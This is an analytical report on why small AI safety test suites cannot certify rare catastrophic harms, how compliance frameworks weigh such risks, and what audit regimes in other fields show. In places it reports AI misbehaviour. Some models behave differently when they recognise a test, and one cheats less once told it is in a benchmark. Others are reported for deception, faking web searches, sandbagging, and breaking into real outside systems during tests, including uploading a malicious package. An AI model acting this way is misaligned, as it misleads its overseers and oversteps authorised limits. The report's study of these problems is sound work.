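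Severity enters the calculation through τ. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, and that O is the prior odds of elevated risk. The rule that minimises expected loss is then

τ = 1 / (L × O)

A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay needs a τ of 0.01. This takes 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. A more catastrophic failure requires a smaller τ, so if it is also rarer, the test needs more trials for both reasons. An organisation whose risk register no longer records how severe a failure would be has no sound basis for choosing τ.

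### Eight test suites

Kaur applies these calculations to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The measures include statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference between two systems, and the chance of false certification, or how often a system with a given harm rate would still produce a clean result. The table covers four of the suites. The last figure for HarmBench comes from applying Kaur's formula to its 400 prompts.

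| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% |

None of the eight suites reaches the conventional 80% power at this harm rate, which would take about 3,700 prompts per system. Certifying a single system is easier. Keeping false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has.

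Kaur describes the suites as several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms. The size of the gap depends on the standard. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% would take 299,572 prompts, which is 143 times as many as SafetyBench has and 576 times as many as AdvBench has.

Kaur assumes the harm rates, so the audit compares the suites only by their number of prompts. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur acknowledges both points but includes these two suites because people cite all eight to support similar claims about deployment.

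### Why one campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

Kaur's formula also works for adaptive red teaming if the two harm rates are replaced with the red team's chances of success. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign then provides

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits

Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much. If another team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns provide only 2.92 bits.

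A high success rate therefore proves little on its own. If the team broke 90% of both kinds of system, its failure to break one would not indicate which kind it was.

These probabilities are hard to estimate. To measure q₁, a developer needs a reference model it knows is unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial, since an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has completed only one.

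An unsuccessful red-team campaign makes it less likely that the system has a weakness this team could find, but it does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter the harm. For a catastrophe that requires a skilled attacker, the campaign is probably more relevant than a test that measures that rate.

### Independence, realistic inputs and scoring

Prompts in a benchmark often come in families based on the same template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

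1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 independent trials, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.

Published results may not contain enough information for any such correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports a harmful response for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

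The test inputs must also resemble those the system will receive, because a clean result on one kind of input sets no limit on how often the system fails on another. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks, so this isn't necessarily a defect, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do.

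Small differences in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a question about how to demean someone because of their gender, they estimated that the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about 5 in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to get one, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000.

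The harm rate also depends on the scoring rule. A strict judge that counts borderline responses as failures will record a higher rate, which can move a category above Kaur's boundary. Testers can therefore learn more by counting near misses, if near misses and real failures tend to occur together. A lax judge weakens a clean result. If it misses half of the real failures, 520 clean trials limit the true rate to about 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

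### Models that recognise a test

A larger sample cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Current models are good at distinguishing tests from real conversations when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

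A model that can recognise a test may still behave normally in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One study it cites found that a model's statements that it was being tested had little effect on its answers, while another found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training on information about evaluations can make a model behave more safely in them even when it never mentions being tested. Checking what a model writes about a test may therefore not be enough to show whether the test changed its behaviour.

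An experiment posted on the LessWrong forum suggests that the effect can be large and can change between model versions. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told each model, in a line added to a task, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one altered prompt.

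OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the stated purpose was correct and reduced it if the purpose was wrong. This may help explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark.

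A clean result overstates a model's safety if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and understates it if the model behaves worse. Developers do not always publish which way awareness of a test changes behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no indication of how it changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

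Realistic inputs may reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write another. On three measures of test awareness, these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. The inputs are also more representative, but because they come from past users, they cannot include attacks that nobody has tried.

### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

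A clean result treats every trial as a simple pass, but some passes are closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, then convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

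Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ tends to fall along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to estimate the risk from the worst query in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were underestimates.

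Those errors are large, but the forecasts are still more informative about rare failures than a clean result is, because 520 trials without a failure are almost as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in a billion. The main weakness is the assumption that queries in deployment will be of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts against shifts in the kind of query or against attackers who adapt.

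Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a forecast can fail badly when the test lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million is especially dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. If responses to common prompts reveal little about responses to the dangerous ones, no forecast based on the common prompts can succeed.

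Other methods make rare outputs easier to observe. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they alter a model's internal activations to create a less safe version that produces harmful outputs more often. They then weight each harmful output by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

so that an output that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts for only a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. When they took 10,000 responses to each of 313 queries instead of one, the share that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% to 74%.

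*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends importance sampling to events as rare as 1 in a billion by changing the model's weights. On the small model GPT-2, the error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million was within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, averaged across events. Liu and colleagues avoid creating a second model by pausing the original partway through its responses and drawing more samples from those that seem to be heading towards harm. They then weight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

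These methods need access to a model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. They also estimate how often a given prompt leads to harm, but the risk in deployment depends on which prompts people send. Yang and colleagues tested models far smaller than current leading ones, partly because checking the estimates requires so many samples.

Small samples can also suggest patterns that are not there. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly extremely toxic responses become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts per condition, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to change this measure by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A forecast that relies on this measure could therefore look well supported and still be wrong.

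Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates observed after release, and most were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved a form of deception in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later observed 35.2, or 21 times as many. On average, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, though the forecasts did better for most rates that changed substantially. Williams and colleagues also warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. By the formula for a clean result, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

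### What "tested, no failures" can claim

Failures A and B received the same score on the risk matrix but would need very different entries. A occurs in 30% of sessions and costs $100, while B occurs in one session in a million and costs $1 billion. Suppose the company runs 520 independent, realistic trials and sees neither.

For failure A, this is more than enough. A system that failed 30% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of passing even ten trials in a row. The company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure occurs in fewer than 0.6% of uses like those tested. At that limit, the expected loss is about 57 cents per session.

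Although failure B exists, a set of 520 trials has a 99.95% chance of not producing it. The upper limit on the rate is the same 0.6%, but at $1 billion per failure, the expected loss could be as high as $5.7 million per session. The entry can include the fact that testers ran 520 trials without observing the failure, but the trials don't show that the failure is unlikely.

Kaur recommends that developers say openly when clean results cannot certify a category of harm, and name the other evidence they rely on. That evidence could include a forecast with its known errors, or an adaptive campaign by a team with a measured record. For the bank, restricting the assistant to the logged-in customer's account would probably be more convincing than either, because engineers can inspect the rule that enforces the limit. The rule may contain mistakes, but engineers can look for them without waiting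 for a one-in-a-million conversation.

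## Do compliance frameworks favour common failures over rare catastrophic ones?

A company that cannot run enough tests to rule out a one-in-a-million failure can still prioritise it, for example by limiting what the system can reach. Critics of compliance doubt that companies do this. They argue that the frameworks neglect catastrophic risk, that audits reward whatever is easy to document, and that organisations therefore spend their money on common failures. The first claim is mostly wrong for NIST's framework, although its provisions on catastrophe are weaker than they first appear. The claim about audits has more support, but there is almost no direct evidence about spending.

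### Catastrophic risk in NIST's framework

In its concept paper for the framework, NIST called for an emphasis on the combined risk from unlikely but severe effects, and on keeping increasingly powerful AI systems aligned. While NIST was still drafting the framework, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed guidance for standards that would address society-wide catastrophes. In the executive summary of the finished framework, however, NIST notes only that AI risks can have a high or low probability and a high or low impact.

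The strongest provision in NIST's finished framework, from the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), is that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risks. NIST also defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, and wants the highest risks to get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. These provisions do not favour common failures over rare catastrophic ones.

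However, NIST does not define "present". Hypothetical failure B occurs in one session in a million and costs $1 billion. One manager might consider the risk present because the system can produce the failure, while another might wait for some sign that it is about to happen. NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, so the organisation decides. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to set tolerances, which is arguably the case for catastrophic AI risk.

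The advice on stopping is also separate from the 72 subcategories that compliance teams work through. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists them, and none contains the word "catastrophic", though several are still relevant to a failure like B.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should do | How it could still neglect failure B |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 5.1 | Document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, from past uses, incident reports, outside feedback or other data | Nobody has past uses or incident reports for a failure that has never happened |
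| MEASURE 1.1 | Start with the most significant risks, and document those it will not or cannot measure | It can write that B is impossible to measure and leave it there |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques | It only has to consider them |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether development or deployment should proceed | It chooses the level of risk at which the answer is no |
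| MANAGE 1.2 | Rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods | B may rank low because nobody knows how to treat it |

MANAGE 1.2 comes closest to a built-in preference for common failures because it prioritises risks partly by whether there is a known remedy, which common failures usually have. When two risks are equally large, starting with the fixable one is sensible. But the same criterion can keep a severe risk without a remedy near the bottom of the list for years, even though the right treatment might be to withdraw the system.

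MEASURE 1.1 works in the other direction. In it, NIST already asks for something close to Kaur's advice that developers say openly when clean tests cannot certify a category of harm. An auditor who requested the list of unmeasured risks could find B on it even if every metric looked good. NIST also warns that an unmeasurable risk is not necessarily high or low, and that people can oversimplify or game their measurements.

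One piece of NIST's advice on priorities is out of date. NIST suggests that systems which interact only with other computer systems and were trained on non-sensitive data may need less initial attention than systems that affect people or use personal data. By 2026, an AI agent that interacts only with other computers may be able to break into them. Few large language models would meet the training-data condition, and NIST adds that systems which interact only with computers can still have wider safety effects. Even so, an organisation that judged importance mainly by contact with people would overlook some of its most dangerous systems.

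### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks alphabetically, which is why help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes first.

NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence and left out "speculative" risks from more advanced future systems. This limit was practical because no organisation can prepare for every imaginable risk. But it makes the profile less likely to cover unprecedented failures, which have no track record until they occur.

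An organisation that bases its estimate of the likelihood of CBRN misuse on NIST's July 2024 profile is relying on evidence more than two years old. The profile reported that, in recent research, language models gave little more help than an ordinary search engine in planning biological attacks, and it recommended continued monitoring. Less than a year later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with CBRN weapons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra capability a person gains from an AI system.

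The profile's suggested actions take catastrophe more seriously. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, and under GOVERN 1.3, on how much risk management an organisation needs, six of the seven actions have the CBRN tag. NIST advises organisations to:

- set minimum thresholds for approving deployment
- prepare a test plan for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before developing highly capable models
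- have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk

Elsewhere, NIST recommends involving national security professionals and protecting whistleblowers who report a danger to public safety. It also suggests, under MEASURE 2.6, regularly checking whether people can get around the system's safety measures, which is a start on measuring adaptivity.

The tags themselves are less reliable. NIST advises organisations to document every generative AI risk they cannot measure quantitatively, but tags this action only with information integrity, the category that includes disinformation. It tags red teaming for unforeseen failures, under MAP 5.1, only with information security. A team that filtered the profile for CBRN would miss both actions, although it would find others that mention red teaming.

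The suggested actions also favour content provenance, which is fairly measurable. Under MEASURE 1.1, where organisations are supposed to start with their most significant risks, five of the nine actions mention the origin or provenance of digital content. NIST explains that the working group behind the profile concentrated on four topics, including provenance. The emphasis therefore reflects the group's remit rather than a judgement that fake images are the most serious risk from AI.

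NIST's appendix on red teaming describes exercises by members of the public, by experts, by both together, and by people working with AI. The choice of testers matters for weapons risks, because most members of the public could not tell whether a model's instructions would work. NIST warns that testers' backgrounds affect the quality of the results and that the results need further analysis before they influence governance. However, the appendix has no format for recording a finding's severity or the effort the attack took.

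### Risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the balance between common and catastrophic failures almost entirely to the organisation. According to Speeki, a compliance vendor, an organisation bases its risk criteria on its own risk appetite and may use qualitative or quantitative methods, as long as the process is consistent and documented. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the organisation compares its risks with its AI objectives.

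Suppose two companies each have a system with failure B. Under its criteria, one company refers any failure that could cost more than $100 million to its board. The other accepts any failure with a likelihood below one in 10,000. Both can document their criteria and apply them consistently, but the second company accepts B without discussion. An auditor might question whether its criterion separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the standard gives no figure to compare it with.

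The requirement to assess harm to individuals and societies limits this freedom slightly, but the company can still decide how much weight to give that harm.

Companies may also fail to list the catastrophe at all. The AI Standards Hub, in a series on early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001, reports that these businesses want to treat AI risks like any other risk but find them more subjective. They also find possible risks hard to identify, largely because the systems change so quickly. Such a company will probably begin with failures it has already seen.

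### The Berkeley profile

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to fill these gaps without replacing NIST's framework. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* arranges guidance for developers of the largest models under NIST's own subcategories. Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke had worked on the 2022 proposal for standards on catastrophic risk.

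The profile's main addition is a minimum. NIST lets users choose among its subcategories, but Barrett and colleagues name nine high-priority steps that every user of their profile should take. Several of them make NIST's wording stricter:

| Subcategory | NIST's version | The Berkeley version |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Determine and document risk tolerances | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, with NIST's advice on halting as an example |
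| MAP 5.1 | Document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts |
| MEASURE 1.1 and 3.2 | Document unmeasured risks and consider ways to track them | Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether to proceed | Check or update all the high-priority steps before major decisions on development or deployment |

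Barrett and colleagues also list factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic, such as misuse for weapons, deception of humans, and loss of control over a system. The January 2025 version expands the guidance on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on tests for dangerous capabilities.

The profile is voluntary, like NIST's framework, and an organisation that adopts it still chooses its own thresholds. It also uses NIST's numbering, so a compliance tag with only "MAP 5.1" doesn't show whether a company looked for catastrophic impacts or documented a few ordinary ones. A customer would have to ask which version the company followed.

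### Do audits reward what is easy to evidence?

Of the 72 subcategories in NIST's Core, 38 mention documents or documentation. Only three involve demonstrating something about the system itself: MEASURE 2.3 on performance, 2.5 on validity and reliability, and 2.6 on safety. Anyone assessing an organisation against the Core will find documents much easier to check than most other things, even though NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

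Companies can document fixes to common failures more easily than fixes to rare ones. If a company reduces failure A from 30% of sessions to 3%, it can show an auditor the original finding, the repair and a convincing retest. If it makes failure B, which is rare, ten times less likely, the results of an ordinary test will almost certainly look the same as before. A compliance team that wants a strong file therefore has a reason to work on A. This incentive follows from the statistics and the wording of the controls, but no published survey of auditors appears to have checked whether audits really have this effect.

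Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its AI agent has no meaningful safeguards at the moment it acts. The NIST and ISO documents describe how to manage risk, but they don't define which actions an agent may take or how software should check them. An agent can also take steps that each look harmless but together produce an unacceptable result.

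Koch proposes rewriting each objective as a record with seven parts: who acts, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the owner. The bank could write one for a rule that limits its assistant to the logged-in customer's account. The software would refuse and log any request the assistant made for another account, and a named manager would be accountable for the rule. An auditor can check this rule far more easily than a statement that the bank has evaluated its assistant's security.

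Rules of this kind could themselves favour simple failures, because Koch recommends automatic enforcement mainly where software can observe the relevant facts before the action and apply a clear rule. But Koch also gives weight to irreversible harm and sends ambiguous, high-impact decisions to a person. In a worked example about an agent that buys supplies, software enforces the list of approved vendors, while human reviewers and auditors judge whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly. A company that followed this method would not have to drop a catastrophic risk just because it was hard to reduce to a rule.

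Koch's position paper uses one invented case and relies on public summaries of the ISO standards. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to verify their risk treatment, so an organisation with an unprotected agent could conform only if its risk assessment missed the danger or its criteria accepted it. Either is plausible, since the organisation writes its own criteria.

### A simulated lender

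*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, July 2026) examines what might happen to NIST's framework inside a consumer lending company. In the experiment, the language model GPT-5.5 stood in for real employees, playing a senior executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system.

Each role dealt with two systems, a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan and a language-model assistant for the staff who decide on loans. For each system there were three problems:

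- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group
- staff who had come to rely too heavily on the system

Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model then scored.

All 120 responses applied the framework sensibly from the assigned role. Only 57 had what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, which in practice meant the work reached somebody with the authority to act and the decision returned to the people who had to carry it out. Only 22 plausibly reduced the risk. All 30 responses from the senior executive had governance value, compared with 18 of 30 from the business-line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. Red-team findings usually start close to the system owner, so this would be discouraging if real companies behaved the same way.

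The type of problem also mattered. The apparent disparity led to governance value in 28 of 40 responses, compared with 16 for the weakly justified refusal and 13 for over-reliance. Simons and Broniatowski explain that a disparity triggers familiar processes in fair-lending law and compliance. When staff relied too heavily on the language-model assistant, none of the 20 responses reduced the risk. If this pattern holds more widely, it would also be hard to get attention for a new kind of catastrophic risk, because few companies have an established process for handling it. But the experiment didn't include a catastrophic problem, so it cannot show that companies neglect such risks in favour of common ones.

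The study's design also largely determined some of the results. The scoring treated risk reduction as a further step beyond governance value, so, unsurprisingly, none of the 63 responses without governance value reduced risk. Executives also have more authority by definition. Simons and Broniatowski limit their claims to the simulated responses and propose repeating the test with real teams.

### Where the money goes

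No published survey appears to show how organisations divide their spending between common and catastrophic AI failures. Even if most of the money went to common failures, compliance frameworks might not be the cause. Most organisations that use NIST's framework do not develop the most powerful models. The bank's assistant can leak addresses, but the bank has little control over whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Such an organisation may be right to spend mainly on common failures.

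To show that frameworks shift spending, researchers would have to compare organisations that have similar systems, some using a framework and some not, or follow the same organisations before and after they adopt one. NIST writes that using its framework will not by itself provide the right incentives.

A test result can outweigh a company's commercial plans, as a recent OpenAI decision shows. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

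OpenAI applied its own standards, so the decision is weak evidence about NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The company also did not have to choose between measurable failures and severe ones. Deception was frequent enough to show up in tests, and it matters partly because it could lead to something much worse. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Laws aimed at catastrophe

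Some governments have written compliance rules specifically for severe harm from the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act requires their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises both laws. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

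| Regime | What developers must assess | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, with model evaluations and adversarial testing | A safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by methods that the developer describes in a published framework | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days |
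| New York RAISE Act | The risks covered by a safety framework that the developer must publish | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in the other two states | Much the same, with an annual independent audit from 2028 |

These rules show that compliance does not have to favour common failures. Under the EU code, a developer cannot leave weapons or loss of control out of its assessment just because neither has happened yet. Evaluators are also supposed to match the effort and skill that realistic, adaptive attackers would use to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so a low success rate against a fixed list of prompts would not be enough.

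SB 53 legally defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous behaviour. A developer therefore cannot use its own definition to exclude an inconvenient case.

But SB 53 leaves developers much of the freedom they have under NIST's framework. It does not prescribe particular tests or set a maximum probability of catastrophe. A developer has to publish its own thresholds and explain how it uses national and international standards, so its published framework may well draw on documents like NIST's and ISO's. Publication at least lets outsiders criticise a weak threshold that might otherwise appear only in an internal risk register.

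If the Illinois audits only cover whether a developer followed its own framework, auditors could approve a company that faithfully applies a poor threshold. They may be able to judge whether the threshold makes sense if they can also read the red-team findings. Nobody will know how useful the audits are before 2028, and it is also too early to know whether any of these rules make a catastrophe less likely.

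### Anthropic's certificate and its 2026 incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes them. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

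Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. These certificates normally last three years, with annual audits, so Anthropic probably still held one when the incidents occurred.

The incidents alone don't show that the certificate failed. Certifying a management system does not guarantee that every test environment is properly isolated, and this certificate may not have covered these tests. Accidents are also compatible with a working management system, provided that the organisation investigates them and corrects the causes. Anthropic investigated and published its conclusions, which is consistent with a working system but does not prove that it had one.

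Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also accidentally entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. To find out whether certification helps, researchers would need to compare how often such incidents happen at certified and uncertified developers that run similar tests.

The audit records would be more revealing than the incidents. There would be a good case that the audit had missed something important if Anthropic had never assessed the risk that a model under test could reach the internet, and the auditors had accepted that omission for tests within the certificate's scope. The case would be much weaker if Anthropic had identified the risk and chosen a reasonable safeguard that somebody then misconfigured.

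The incidents also show a gap in the laws on catastrophic risk. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require actual injury or death. A developer may also have to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no concealment and reported no injuries, so the four break-ins would probably not have triggered a mandatory report, even though a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about such near misses.

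### The opposite worry

Some people have the opposite concern, that focusing too much on catastrophe draws attention away from harms that already happen every day. NIST reports, for example, that services that generate non-consensual intimate images have moved from niche forums to mainstream online businesses. These images disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities, and can contribute to declining mental health and suicidal thoughts.

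A law with a high severity threshold can exclude such harms entirely. Failure A costs only $100 each time, so no single incident would come close to SB 53's threshold, even though the total would be about $3 billion a year in a product with 100 million annual sessions. Llama Scout's instructions for self-harm would also fall outside the definition, even if they contributed to many separate deaths. Other laws may cover these cases, so a narrow statute isn't necessarily a mistake, but lawmakers and companies would be wrong to treat compliance with it as proof that a model is safe in general.

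The planned revision of NIST's framework could add to the problem, because the references the White House wants removed mostly concern frequent harms rather than rare catastrophes. The deletions would leave NIST's advice on halting unchanged but might remove some of its guidance on everyday harm.

The two kinds of harm sometimes overlap. Barrett and colleagues include correlated failures among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic. If thousands of organisations use the same model, an ordinary mistake can affect all of them at once. Some safeguards also protect against both kinds of harm. For example, the bank's rule about account access would prevent the assistant from giving away one customer's address and stop an attacker from using the assistant to collect everyone's.

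## What happened when other fields turned hostile tests into checklists?

No study appears to have measured whether AI compliance leads organisations to fix what red teams find. Older fields offer better evidence. Payment companies, armed forces and airports have spent years turning the results of hostile tests into certificates, scores and lists of corrective actions. Researchers and government auditors have checked what happened to the weaknesses those tests found.

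Organisation studies offers two explanations for why such systems might fail. The first comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them to. When the procedures do not suit the daily work, staff keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The organisation keeps its reputation, and staff work much as they did before.

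Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely examine an activity directly, because there is too much of it or they lack the expertise, so they examine the organisation's own system of checks instead. The audit can then be accurate about that system but reveal little about the activity itself.

If decoupling is at work, an organisation's records should differ from its practice, and its practice should improve shortly before an inspection. Power's problem, by contrast, can arise even when every record is true. For example, the bank from earlier sections could honestly document its verification measures while its assistant gave away addresses.

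### Payment-card scanners

Businesses that accept card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which a council of the major card brands maintains. Most online shops never have an on-site audit. They fill in a questionnaire and pay a vendor to run a quarterly scan of their website from outside. The scan is a simple hostile test in which software probes the site for known weaknesses. The vendor certifies the shop once it has fixed the weaknesses that the vendor considers disqualifying.

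Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which an outside scanner could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six vendors, fixed only what each vendor demanded, and repeated the scan until the shop passed. Two of the vendors share one scanning system, so the table has five rows.

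| Price | Approved by the council? | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification | Of those left, flaws the scanner had detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| $2,995 or $495 a year, depending on the vendor | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
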